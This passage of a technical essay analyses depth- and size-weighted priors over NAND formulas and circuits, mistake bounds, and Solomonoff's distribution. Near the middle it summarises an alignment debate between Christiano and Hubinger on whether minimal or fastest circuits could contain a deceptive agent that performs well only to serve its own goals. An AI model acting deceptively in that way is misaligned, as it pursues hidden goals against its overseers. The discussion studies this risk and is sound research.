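| NOT x; NOT y | 0, 1, 0 each | 16 each | 18.3 each |
| "if x then y"; "if y then x" | 0, 0, 6 each | 6 each | 6.4 each |
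| constant 1 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4.6 |
| AND | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| OR | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| "x and not y"; "y and not x" | none | 0 | 1.0 each |
| XOR | none | 0 | 0.8 |
| NOR; constant 0 | none | 0 | 0.2 each |
| "x equals y" | none | 0 | 0.1 |
| Left for greater depths | | 32 | 16 |

Formulas up to depth 2 give the functions a total weight of 224/256, and all deeper levels together contribute the remaining 32/256, since 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/8. We can calculate this remainder without listing the deeper formulas, so we can give a guaranteed range for each function's weight. NAND's weight, for instance, is between 37.3/256 and 53.3/256.

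Giving equal weight to all 38 formulas of depth at most 2 made "if x then y" six times as probable as NOT x. The depth-weighted prior reverses that order. NOT x has one formula of depth 1, which weighs as much as sixteen formulas of depth 2, and "if x then y" has only six formulas of depth 2. The number of formulas still matters at a given depth. NAND gets twice the weight of NOT x because it has two formulas of depth 1.

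Every function now has a positive weight, including XOR, which the cut-off at depth 2 had excluded. XOR's 72 formulas of depth 3 give it a weight of 72/22,528, or about 1 in 313, before counting deeper formulas.

The deeper formulas spread their mass unevenly over the sixteen functions. For a given setting of x and y, let p be the share of formulas of depth at most n that return 1. A NAND gate returns 0 only when both formulas beneath it return 1, so at the next depth the share is close to 1 − p². The share stays constant only at p ≈ 0.618. From any other value, it moves away from 0.618 and ends up alternating between almost 0 and almost 1. At large even depths, nearly all formulas return 1 on x=1, y=1 and 0 on the other three inputs, so they compute AND. At large odd depths nearly all compute NAND, and at depth 11 more than 80% already do. NAND formulas evidently do not meet Savický's conditions,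 under which deep formulas compute all functions equally often.

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a different model, a layered machine in which each node computes a random Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two inputs, a single node computes each of the sixteen functions with probability 1/16. Adding one layer raises the probability of the constant 1 to 17%, and adding three raises it to 31%. In the limit of infinite depth, the machine computes constant 1 or constant 0, each with probability one half. Fink's intuitive explanation is that every layer has the same positive chance of all its nodes being constant, and once that happens the output is constant too. Before the collapse, there is a stage in which the simpler non-constant functions become exponentially more likely.

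A prior with equal weights on all formulas up to a large maximum depth would therefore put almost all its weight on AND or on NAND, depending on whether that depth is even or odd. The depth-weighted prior limits this effect because all formulas deeper than 10 together get less than 1/2,000 of the total weight.

### Learning from one row of data

Suppose the record has a single row, f(1,1) = 0. Of the functions with weight to depth 2, only NAND, NOT x and NOT y return 0 there, and they weigh 32 + 16 + 16 = 64. All three also return 1 when both inputs are 0. Some of the deeper formulas fit the record too, but their total weight is at most 32. Even if all of them fitted and all returned 0 on the unseen input, the probability of f(0,0) = 1 would be

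64 / (64 + 32) = 2/3.

So the probability is at least 2/3, whereas before the update it was at most 112/256, or 44%. One row of data has changed the prediction for a different input, which could never happen with equal weights on the sixteen functions.

Including the 1,408 formulas of depth 3 narrows the range for the updated probability to between 79% and 97%. Of these formulas, 896 return 0 on (1,1) and 1 on (0,0), and 256 return 0 on both. With deeper levels included, the probability settles at about 95%, up from about 39% before the update.

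The bound of 2/3 doesn't depend on whether NAND(x, y) and NAND(y, x) count as one formula or two. On the input (1,1), every formula of depth 1 returns 0. Every formula of depth 2 has at least one of these feeding its output gate, so it returns 1 and contradicts the record. The formulas of depth 1 all return 1 on (0,0), and their total mass is 1/4 either way. Only the 1/8 at greater depths is unknown, so the bound is still 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/8), which is 2/3.

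The bound depends on the gates. Formulas built only from AND and OR never return 0 on (1,1), so none of them fits the record. With NAND gates, the shallowest formulas that return 0 on (1,1) do so by negation, which also makes them return 1 on (0,0).

Adding the second row of the earlier record, f(0,1) = 1, eliminates NOT y and leaves NAND with 32 and NOT x with 16. They disagree about f(1,0). With equal weights, the probability that f(1,0) = 1 kept changing with the cut-off. Under the depth-weighted prior, it converges to about 67% as depth increases, because all the levels beyond depth n together weigh only 1/2^(n+1), so each further level can change it less.

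As before, this prediction depends on counting NAND(x, y) and NAND(y, x) as separate formulas.

### How many mistakes the prior allows

The prior also gives a way to predict outputs with an advance limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the correct output becomes known after each prediction. For each new input, the method considers the functions that fit the record so far, adds up the weights of those that return 1 and of those that return 0, and predicts the output with the larger total. If the true function has induced weight w, this method makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes.

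We can prove this by tracking the total weight of the functions that still fit the record. It starts at 1. When a prediction is wrong, the functions that supported it had at least half of the remaining weight, and the new row eliminates all of them. Each mistake therefore cuts the total at least in half, and correct predictions never increase it, so after m mistakes the total is at most 1/2^m. The true function always fits the record, so its weight w is always part of the total. Hence w ≤ 1/2^m, so m ≤ log2(1/w).

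The bound holds even if an opponent who knows the prior chooses both the true function and the order of the inputs. But the proof requires a record without errors, because a single wrong entry would eliminate the true function.

*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives a bound of the same form, up to a constant factor, for a weighted majority vote among computer programs.

If the method gave the correct output probability p, its loss on that output is log2(1/p) bits. Over all possible inputs, these losses add up to exactly log2(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true function. This is because the probabilities multiply to the weight left at the end, when only the true function fits. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the total, because the correct output had a probability of at most one half.

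Take XOR on two inputs, where the method's total loss is at most 8.3 bits. If the first input is (1,1), the method predicts 1 and gives the correct output, 0, a probability of 32%. If (0,0) comes next, it predicts 1 with 95% confidence and is wrong again. These two mistakes use up 6 of the 8.3 bits, and the remaining algorithms hold less than 2% of the original weight. A confident mistake uses up more bits than a narrow one, so the method can make fewer of them.

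With two input bits there are only four predictions to make, so a limit of eight mistakes rules nothing out. The limit for NAND is lower. Its formulas up to depth 2 have a total weight of 32/256, which allows at most three mistakes, and adding the formulas of depth 3 lowers the limit to two.

With more inputs the bound becomes much stronger. Twenty input bits have 1,048,576 possible settings. A function with a formula of depth d needs at most d + 1 + log2 N(d) bits, where N(d) is now the number of formulas of depth d on twenty inputs.

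| Depth of a formula for the true function | Most mistakes in 1,048,576 predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 38 |
| 4 | 74 |

If the true function is the XOR of two of the twenty bits, and the predictor doesn't know which two, the limit is 38 mistakes. Counting all 72 formulas of depth 3 on those two bits lowers the limit to 32.

No prior can give a useful limit on mistakes for most functions. The weights sum to one, so at most 2^m functions can have a weight of 1/2^m or more. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of twenty bits, so for more than 99.9% of them the bound allows over 1,048,566 mistakes. The depth-weighted prior gives its useful limits to the small minority of functions that have shallow formulas or very many formulas. The proof does not show whether the functions found in practice belong to that minority, which is an empirical question.

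A simpler method predicts with the shallowest formulas that fit the record. Wyeth and Sturtivant analyse the equivalent method for circuits, which predicts with those that have the fewest gates. If all the smallest circuits that fit the record agree on a wrong output, the new row rules them all out, so the smallest size that fits rises by at least one gate. The number of these unanimous mistakes therefore can't exceed the number of gates in the smallest circuit for the true function. The same argument works for depth, so the shallowest formulas make at most three unanimous mistakes on XOR, even with twenty inputs.

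That figure looks far better than 32, but it leaves out the cases where the shallowest formulas disagree and the method has to guess. For these cases, Wyeth and Sturtivant prove an upper limit that they describe as weak. It equals the number of functions that have a circuit no larger than the true function's. Carried over to depth 3 with twenty inputs, that number is at least 39 million, more than the number of predictions. The majority method has no separate category for ties, because a wrong guess removes half the weight even when the split is exactly equal. Its limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas instead of the number itself.

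The majority method is hard to carry out, though. Wyeth and Sturtivant point out that listing circuits up to a maximum size approximates their prior to any desired accuracy, since evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its number of gates. Listing formulas up to a maximum depth also works, with an error no larger than the total weight of the deeper levels. But that error must be small compared with the combined weight of the functions that fit the record, which shrinks as the record grows. Once that weight is one billionth, formulas down to a depth of about 30 could still change the majority. With twenty inputs, there are 31 billion formulas at depth 3 alone and about 10^21 at depth 4, which is too many to list.

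## Weighting by depth or by size

Wyeth and Sturtivant's prior works like the depth-weighted one, but groups circuits by size. All circuits with g gates share a total probability ν(g) equally. Any probabilities ν(g) that sum to one will work, but Wyeth and Sturtivant had ν(g) = 1/2^(g+1) in mind. These halve with each added gate, and are the same values used for depth.

They weight by size because of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations for the same data. They take the simpler circuit to be the one with fewer gates.

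The weight of a single circuit depends on how many others have the same size. With k input bits, the first gate has k choices for each of its two inputs, the second has k + 1 because it can also use the first gate's output, and so on. Any gate or input bit can serve as the circuit's output. There are therefore at most

(g + k) × k² × (k + 1)² × ... × (k + g − 1)²

circuits with g gates. For two input bits and five gates, this comes to 3,628,800.

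### Predicting with the smallest circuits

The full prior sums over infinitely many circuits, so Wyeth and Sturtivant analyse the shortcut of predicting with the smallest circuits that fit. Their predictor goes through the 2^k rows of a function's truth table in order. They count an error only when all the smallest circuits give the same wrong output, and a tie when the circuits disagree. As before, each error raises the smallest size that fits, so the predictor never makes more errors than there are gates in the smallest circuit for the true function.

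Theorem 1 turns this limit into a probability. If we draw the true function from the prior, the probability of at most N errors is at least

ν(0) + ν(1) + ... + ν(N).

This sum is the probability of drawing a circuit with at most N gates. Such a circuit computes a function that needs at most N gates, so the predictor makes at most N errors on it. With the masses 1/2^(g+1), the sum is 1 − 1/2^(N+1), so there is a 99.9% chance of at most nine errors. This holds for any number of input bits, including twenty, where the table has over a million rows.

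The number of errors also has a lower limit. We can make a circuit correct on one more row by testing for that input and changing the output there. Wyeth and Sturtivant allow 2k gates for this, where k is the number of input bits, which is enough with AND, OR and NOT gates. With NAND gates alone, the same design can take up to 3k − 1. Each error raises the smallest circuit size by at most this amount, so a function that needs many gates always causes many errors. If its smallest circuit has 1,000 NAND gates and there are 20 input bits, the predictor makes between 17 and 1,000 errors.

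Theorem 2 allows the level masses to change as the number of input bits grows. It requires a cut-off on size that grows more slowly than the number of rows, with the total mass below the cut-off tending to one. Wyeth and Sturtivant call such a family of priors ν-stable. For such a family, the share of rows with an error tends to zero, with probability tending to one. This follows from Theorem 1 because the cut-off also limits the number of errors. The condition fails if, for instance, every size from 1 to 2^k gets the same mass, because any cut-off that grows more slowly than 2^k then covers a vanishing share of the total.

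Theorem 3 also covers ties, but it requires the level masses to be the same for every number of input bits. At each tie, one of the smallest circuits computes a function that matches the true one on all earlier rows and differs on this row. These functions are all different, because each first differs from the true function at a different row, and none needs more gates than the true function. So there can't be more ties than functions with circuits that small. For a fixed number of gates, the number of such functions grows at most like a power of k, while the number of rows doubles with each extra input bit. In the long run, the predictor is therefore right on almost every row, again with a probability that tends to one.

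The long-run result applies only to very large tables. For a function that needs three gates, the limit on ties from the circuit count above exceeds the number of rows until there are 37 input bits, when the table has 137 billion rows.

All three theorems assume that the true function is drawn from the prior. They show that the smallest circuits are a good substitute for the full prior if that assumption holds, but the theorems give no evidence that real functions have small circuits.

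Wyeth and Sturtivant remark that few of their results depend on how circuits compute. All three proofs also work for NAND formulas sorted by depth, so they give no reason to prefer size over depth. For a fixed depth, the number of formulas again grows like a power of k. To choose between the two priors, we have to compare the weights they assign.

### Why deep formulas cost so much

The cost of a formula in bits has two parts. One comes from the level mass, and the other from dividing that mass among all the formulas in the level:

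cost = −log2(level mass) + log2(number of formulas in the level).

For NAND formulas on two inputs, sorted by depth with masses 1/2^(n+1), the parts are as follows.

| Depth n | Bits from the level mass | Bits from the division | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 | 42 | 48 |

At depth 5, halving the mass from each level to the next accounts for only 6 of the 48 bits of penalty. The other 42 come from dividing the level's mass among its formulas. The number of formulas roughly squares with each level, so the bits from this division roughly double, and at depth n they come to about 1.31 × 2^n.

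We can read this figure as the number of bits needed to describe a full tree, with one bit for each of the 2^n leaves to record whether it is x or y. Most formulas at a given depth are close to full trees, and all formulas at that depth have equal weight, so a formula with few gates takes as many bits as the rest.

A formula's prior probability falls much more slowly when we group the same formulas by size. The number of tree shapes with g gates is a Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for zero to five gates), and each shape has g + 1 leaves that can be x or y. Adding a gate multiplies the number of formulas by less than eight, which lowers each formula's share by less than 3 bits. If size g gets a total mass of 1/2^(g+1), that mass also halves with each added gate, so a formula's prior probability falls by less than 4 bits per gate.

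### Changing the level masses

Since the level masses add so little to the penalty, they might matter little for predictions too. Wyeth and Sturtivant leave this question open for their own prior, but hope that the data soon make the choice of ν irrelevant. They also suggest that a desirable feature, such as a regular rate of decay, might single out one choice.

Suppose depth n gets the mass 1/((n+1)(n+2)) instead of 1/2^(n+1). The masses are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. They add up to 1 because each equals 1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2), so everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1. A formula of depth 5 now takes 47.4 bits instead of 48, and one of depth 10 takes about 1,351 instead of 1,355.

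The total mass of the deep levels changes much more. Formulas deeper than 10 now have a combined probability of 1/12, compared with 1/2,048 under halving masses.

The two-row record from before shows the effect on predictions. Its first row is f(1,1) = 0 and its second is f(0,1) = 1.

| Prior on two-input formulas | f(0,0) = 1 after the first row | f(1,0) = 1 after both rows |
|---|---|---|
| By depth, masses 1/2^(n+1) | 95.2% | 66.9% |
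| By depth, masses 1/((n+1)(n+2)) | 94.1% | 73.7% |
| By size, masses 1/2^(g+1) | 99.4% | 64.5% |

All three priors make the same predictions, though with different confidence. The masses that decrease more slowly with depth raise the last figure to 73.7% because nearly all formulas at large odd depths compute NAND, which returns 1 on the input (1,0).

Because the masses shrink more slowly, we can also guarantee less without examining deep formulas. After the first row, the formulas of depth 1 have a mass of 1/6, and everything deeper than 2 has 1/4. The guaranteed probability of f(0,0) = 1 therefore falls from 2/3 to (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 2/5, even though the actual probability barely changes.

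Deep formulas tend to compute NAND or AND because of the gate they are built from. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* analyses formulas that grow by applying one fixed gate to independent random formulas from the previous level. As depth grows, some gates, such as XOR gates, lead to equal probabilities for all functions of a certain type. Many gates made only of ANDs and ORs lead to a single threshold function, which returns 1 when at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. With some gates, including NAND, even and odd depths settle on different distributions. The more mass we give to deep levels, the more our predictions depend on such features of the gate, which have little to do with simplicity.

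The shape of the trees also matters. *And/or trees* (2015) studies random formulas of AND and OR gates whose shapes come from random binary search trees, which are usually much shallower than uniformly drawn trees with the same number of gates. The resulting distribution over functions behaves very differently from the one uniformly drawn trees produce, even though the gates are the same.

### Finite average depth, infinite average size

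Halving masses have a drawback of their own, which follows from the formula counts. The average depth of a formula drawn from the depth-weighted prior is

0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/16 + ... = 1.

The average number of gates, however, is infinite, because formulas roughly double in size with each level while the level mass only halves. Formulas double because each output gate has two shallower formulas beneath it. At large depths n, a formula has about 0.8 × 2^n gates on average, about 80% as many as a full tree.

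Since this level has mass 1/2^(n+1), it adds about

0.8 × 2^n / 2^(n+1) = 0.4

gates to the overall average, and so does every other deep level.

The entropy of the prior is infinite for the same reason. Entropy is a lower bound on the average number of bits any code needs to record a formula drawn from the prior. A formula at depth n needs about 1.31 × 2^n bits, so each deep level adds about two thirds of a bit to the entropy.

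Level masses that shrink a little faster solve both problems. If they are proportional to 1/4^n (3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on), each deep level contributes about half as much as the level before. The average formula then has about 0.44 gates, and the entropy is about 2.7 bits. Masses proportional to r^n give finite averages for any r below 1/2, so the halving masses are exactly at the cutoff. The faster decay adds few bits to a formula of depth 5, which goes from 48 bits to 52.4. The masses 1/((n+1)(n+2)) shrink more slowly and make even the average depth infinite.

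An infinite average size doesn't affect the predictions or the limit on mistakes, since both depend only on the weights. But it is a problem for approximating the prior by drawing formulas at random. If evaluating a gate takes a fixed time, the expected time to evaluate one random formula is infinite, so the sampler needs a maximum depth. Weighting by size avoids this problem. If the formulas with g gates share a total mass of 1/2^(g+1), the average number of gates is one, and since each gate adds less than 4 bits, the entropy is finite too.

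### Chains and full trees

The choice between depth and size matters most for formulas that are narrow or wide for their depth. In a chain, each gate after the first combines the previous gate's output with a bare input, so a chain of depth 5 has five gates. A full tree of depth 5 has 31. Their costs in bits, with halving masses throughout, are:

| Prior | Chain of 5 gates | Full tree of 31 gates |
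|---|---|---|
| Formulas by depth | 48 | 48 |
| Formulas by size | 17 | 118 |
| Wyeth and Sturtivant's circuits by size | at most 28 | over 150 |

The figures in the last row come from Wyeth and Sturtivant's upper and lower bounds on the number of circuits. A circuit gets less prior weight than a formula of the same size because gates in a circuit can also reuse earlier outputs, so each level has more members to share its weight.

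Under the depth-weighted prior, the chain and the full tree have the same weight because they belong to the same level. This holds for any choice of level masses, as long as formulas within a level get equal weights. The 1,024 chains of depth 5 are a tiny fraction of the more than four trillion formulas of that depth, but they make up 38% of the 2,688 formulas with five gates.

The gap widens quickly for longer chains. A chain of 20 gates takes about 75 bits when we sort formulas by size and about 1.4 million bits when we sort them by depth.

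The same contrast affects the weights of functions. The six shallowest formulas for "if x then y" are all chains of two gates. The 32 formulas of depth 2 share a mass of 1/8, and so do the 16 formulas with two gates. Sorting by size therefore doubles the combined weight of these six formulas from 6/256 to 6/128. But it lowers the combined weight of the 72 shallowest formulas for XOR, which have depth 3 and five gates each, from about 1/313 to 1/2,389.

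Averaging the two priors gives each formula at least half the weight it has under either one, so each formula takes at most one bit more than under the prior that gives it more weight. The chain of five gates then takes at most about 18 bits, and the full tree at most 49. The extra bit allows at most one more mistake, which seems acceptable. But the average formula size is still infinite, as it is under the depth-weighted prior, unless that prior's level masses shrink faster.

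### Step-by-step computations and lookup tables

A chain is the simplest computation in which every step needs the result of the previous one. Depth counts the steps that have to follow each other, whereas size counts all the steps. For example, there are at least three ways to compute the parity function of 16 bits, which returns 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1.

| Circuit for the parity of 16 bits | Depth | Gates |
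|---|---|---|
| Take in one bit at a time | 45 | 60 |
| Combine the bits in pairs, then the pairs, and so on | 12 | 60 |
| Lookup table | 31 | about 49,000 |

The first two circuits both use 15 copies of the four-gate XOR circuit, which has depth 3. Processing one bit at a time puts the 15 copies in sequence, for a total depth of 45. Combining pairs halves the number of intermediate results each round, so it takes only four rounds, for a total depth of 12.

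The lookup table works for any function of 16 bits. It starts with functions of the first two bits, which need a depth of at most 3. Each further bit s then chooses between two smaller tables a and b through a selector,

NAND(NAND(s, a), NAND(NOT s, b)),

which returns a if s is 1 and b if s is 0. The outputs of a and b pass through two gates in each selector, so 14 further bits add 28 to the depth. There are 16,383 selectors with three gates each, apart from the few NOT gates that they share.

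Weighting by size gives the two XOR circuits the same weight and the lookup table far less. Weighting by depth gives the pairwise circuit the most weight, followed by the lookup table and then the circuit that takes in one bit at a time. A lookup table for k bits has a depth of at most 2k − 1, so the depth-weighted prior gives it more weight than any circuit deeper than that.

This is bad for learning, because tables don't generalise. Changing one entry gives another table with nearly the same depth and number of gates, so a learner who relies on tables can't infer the remaining rows from those seen so far. A depth-weighted learner will tend to memorise if the true rule is a long computation with no shallow equivalent. Parity and many other step-by-step computations have shallow equivalents, but whether all efficient ones do is an open problem in complexity theory.

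For most functions, sorting by size doesn't help either. Daxner and colleagues recall a result that goes back to Riordan and Shannon in the 1940s. If all functions of k bits are equally likely, then as k grows, almost every function needs a number of gates exponential in k. These functions have no circuit much smaller than a table, so a prior that favours small circuits won't make them learnable from a few rows.

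The difference between depth and size has also come up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers have asked whether a speed prior, which favours fast algorithms, would avoid deceptive ones. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent that performs well only to serve its own goals. He suspected it couldn't, because a smaller circuit could leave out the agent's reasoning about whether to perform well.

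In his reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger treats the smallest circuits as the fastest programs. He argues that the smallest circuit that can handle enough different tasks may search for a good method for each one. The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest method, so the method it finds could still be deceptive.

A commenter objected that without a preference for simplicity, a giant lookup table could be faster than any search. Hubinger answered that a smallest circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, so it would not be a giant table. The commenter first replied that running time is proportional to the number of gates on a machine that evaluates them one at a time. He later withdrew this because one such machine doesn't show that speed priors in general favour the smallest circuits. "Fast" can mean few gates in total (size) or a short longest chain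 of gates (depth), and only the second meaning favours tables. Hubinger's answer therefore works for priors on size, but not for priors on depth alone.

Christiano found Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing". He still saw some hope for penalising computation, provided the search for small circuits is itself safe and any search inside the circuit can be made to use the same penalty.

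## Weighting programs by description length

A program can loop, so a short text can describe a very long computation and work for inputs of any length. The natural way to sort programs into levels is by description length, the number of bits in the text. If every string of bits is a valid program, there are 2^L programs of L bits. An obvious first choice is to give each of them a weight of 1/2^L, which halves with every extra bit.

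These weights have an infinite sum. The single program of zero bits weighs 1, the two programs of one bit weigh 1/2 each, the four programs of two bits weigh 1/4 each, and so on. Each of the infinitely many lengths contributes exactly 1, so the sum diverges, as Özkural (2018) notes in *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem*. The weight 1/2^L has the same problem as equal weights on algorithms, because it gives every length the same total weight.

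### Paying for the length

One fix is to give different program lengths unequal total masses, as with the levels of circuits. If the programs of L bits share a total mass of 1/2^(L+1), each has weight 1/2^(2L+1), so its negative log2 weight is 2L + 1 bits. If they instead share a mass of 1/((L+1)(L+2)), which falls more slowly as L grows, the negative log2 weight of each is about L + 2 log2 L bits.

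| Program length in bits | Cost with masses 1/2^(L+1) | Cost with masses 1/((L+1)(L+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 201 | 113.3 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,019.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 1,000,039.9 |

For formulas sorted by depth, choosing between masses that halve at each level and masses that shrink more slowly hardly changed the penalty, because the number of formulas per level grew so fast. The number of programs only doubles with each added bit, so halving the mass at each bit roughly doubles the penalty. The earlier limit on mistakes also applies to programs that always give an answer. If the true program has 1,000 bits, the limit is 2,001 mistakes with the halving masses and 1,019 with the slower ones.

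The penalty can't fall much further. A penalty of L + log2 L bits for every program of length L would give lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on total masses of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have an infinite sum.

Özkural instead numbers the programs and gives program n a weight proportional to 1/n^s, with s slightly above 1. This is a zeta distribution. If shorter programs come first and s is 1.001, a 1,000-bit program gets a weight between about 2^-1012 and 2^-1011. Özkural supports the idea by pointing to similar distributions in nature, such as the sizes of gene families, but these don't show how to weight all possible programs.

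### Programs that mark their own end

The more common fix keeps the weight 1/2^L but restricts which strings count as programs. The set of programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, as in the set {0, 10, 110, 111}. A machine reading these programs from a stream of bits can detect where each one ends, so it can split 0110100 only into 0, 110, 10 and 0.

The weights of these four programs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. By the Kraft inequality, the weights 1/2^L never add up to more than 1 for a prefix-free set, even an infinite one.

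The proof uses an endless series of fair coin tosses, each recorded as a 0 or a 1. The chance that this record begins with a given program of L bits is 1/2^L. The record can't begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. The probabilities for any finite number of programs therefore add up to at most 1. If no finite part of a sum of positive numbers exceeds 1, the whole sum doesn't either. The proof needs only finite additivity, which even de Finetti accepted.

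The set 0, 1, 00 isn't prefix-free, and its weights add up to 5/4. A record that starts with two zeros begins with both 0 and 00, so the sum counts it twice.

Any program can become part of a prefix-free set if it first announces its length. The simplest way is to write L ones, then a zero, then the program, which takes 2L + 1 bits. A shorter way is to write the length in binary and announce only how many digits that number has. The program 10110 has five bits, and five is 101 in binary, so the full text is

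111 0 101 10110.

The three ones indicate that the length has three digits, the zero marks the end of the ones, and the length and the program follow. A 1,000-bit program takes 1,021 bits in this code. Leon Lang describes nearly the same code in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*.

The two repairs add almost the same number of bits to a program's description. Encoding the length with L ones adds exactly as many bits as the halving masses do, and encoding it in binary adds about as many as the masses that shrink more slowly. In both repairs, the extra bits specify the program's length.

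### Solomonoff's distribution

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used such weights to define a prior over everything a computer can output. The usual definition takes a universal Turing machine U, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and requires its programs to form a prefix-free set. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, define the weight of an output x as

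m(x) = the sum of 1/2^L(p) over all programs p that make U output x and halt,

where L(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the probability that U outputs x when coin tosses supply its program. It is also an induced prior, since it adds up the weights of all programs with the same output.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. That program alone contributes 1/2^K(x), so m(x) is at least this large. Leonid Levin proved in his coding theorem that m(x) is also at most a constant times 1/2^K(x), with the same constant for every x. The other programs that output x can therefore raise its weight by at most a constant factor, however many there are.

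Hutter and colleagues give the example of a string of one hundred ones. A fair coin produces it with probability 1/2^100, or about 10^−30, the same as any other string of that length. But a short program can print it, so m gives it far more weight than a typical string, whose shortest program has to contain the whole string.

Unlike the weights of the four programs above, the values of m(x) add up to less than 1. Suppose a small machine runs those four programs as follows:

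- 0 prints 1;
- 10 prints 0;
- 110 runs forever and prints nothing;
- 111 prints 1.

Then m(1) is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and m(0) is 1/4. The total is 7/8 because the remaining program, with weight 1/8, never halts and so produces no output. Every universal machine has programs that never halt. The sum of m(x) over all outputs is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant.

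Dividing the weights by their sum, which is finite, would give a prior that adds up to one, but no algorithm can compute that sum. Hutter and colleagues add that normalising introduces other theoretical weaknesses. One can instead leave the weights as they are and treat "no output" as another possible result.

To predict a growing sequence, Solomonoff's theory uses a related quantity M(x), the probability that the output begins with x. Given x, the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). Some mass is missing here too, because a program may print x and then nothing more. Lang interprets the missing mass as the probability that the sequence ends.

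In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the prediction errors. If the sequence is generated by a computable probability distribution whose shortest description has K bits, the expected squared errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 K. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347. Like the limit on mistakes for circuits, this limit grows with the number of bits needed to specify the truth.

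### The choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine determines which programs are short, so it can change predictions. For example, given a universal machine U, we can define another machine V that reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, V prints ten zeros and then ones forever. If it is 1, V runs the rest as a program for U. V is also universal, since it can run everything that U can.

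Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. On most familiar machines, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros and then ones forever", so another zero looks likely. On V, the program that switches to ones has weight 1/2, so the probability of another zero is below 1/2.

If an eleventh zero arrives, it eliminates V's built-in program. All the remaining programs are programs for U with one extra bit, so from then on V makes the same predictions as U.

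The invariance theorem generalises this. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the Kolmogorov complexity of every string differs by at most c bits between U and V. The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. If the interpreter is c bits long, putting it in front of a program for V gives a program for U that is c bits longer. The weights of any output on the two machines therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^c.

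However, c has no upper limit across all pairs of machines. With a constant of 1,000 bits, one machine can give a string 2^1000 times as much weight as the other. V could just as well have had a built-in program that prints a million zeros before it switches to ones. The theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter over an endless sequence, but it gives no basis for choosing which machine to trust after ten observations, or after a million.

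The weights of single hypotheses can depend on the machine even more. Lang compares two ways of weighting the probability distributions that might have generated a sequence. One gives each distribution the weight 1/2^K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine alters this weight by at most a constant factor. The other uses the probability that random bits describe the distribution. Lang reports an argument by Wyeth that this second weight can change by an unlimited factor. For example, a machine that requires each description to appear twice in a row is still universal, but it gives each description roughly the square of its old weight, which shrinks smaller weights by a larger factor. Even so, both methods lead to the same M, up to a constant factor.

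### Approximating an uncomputable prior

A program's weight is easy to compute from its length. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable as a result, which we can also prove directly. Suppose a program could compute the complexity K(x) of every string x. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program could be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

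We can still approximate m(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2^L to the estimate whenever a program of L bits outputs x and halts. The estimate never falls and approaches m(x), but in general we can't tell how much is still missing. Solomonoff's distribution is therefore uncomputable, unlike the circuit priors, where we know the total mass of the levels not yet examined.

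Defenders of Solomonoff's distribution usually answer the worry about the universal machine by arguing that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the worry about uncomputability by saying that we can use computable approximations, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. An objection from the philosophy of science, which has four premises, holds that nobody can use both replies at once.

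1. An approximation that someone can use has to be a computable prior whose probabilities add up to one.
2. Every computable prior of this kind gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences.
4. Priors that disagree about what has probability zero may never converge, however much data they share.

People usually defend premise 1 by arguing that probabilities that don't add up properly lead to bets with a guaranteed loss, and that a prior nobody can compute doesn't help in making predictions.

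The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved Premise 2 in 1963. His proof constructs a sequence that starts with a zero. Each later bit is the one the prior makes less likely given the bits so far, or either bit if the two are equally likely. Every bit after the first therefore has a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the first n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. Yet the sequence is computable, because the prior is.

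Premise 3 holds because this construction depends on the prior. Nothing stops one approximation from giving positive probability to the sequence that defeats another.

Premise 4 concerns the theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which supports the claim of convergence. The theorem requires that any event with probability zero under one prior also has probability zero under the other. All versions of Solomonoff's distribution meet this condition, since their weights differ by at most a constant factor. Nielsen and Stewart showed in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

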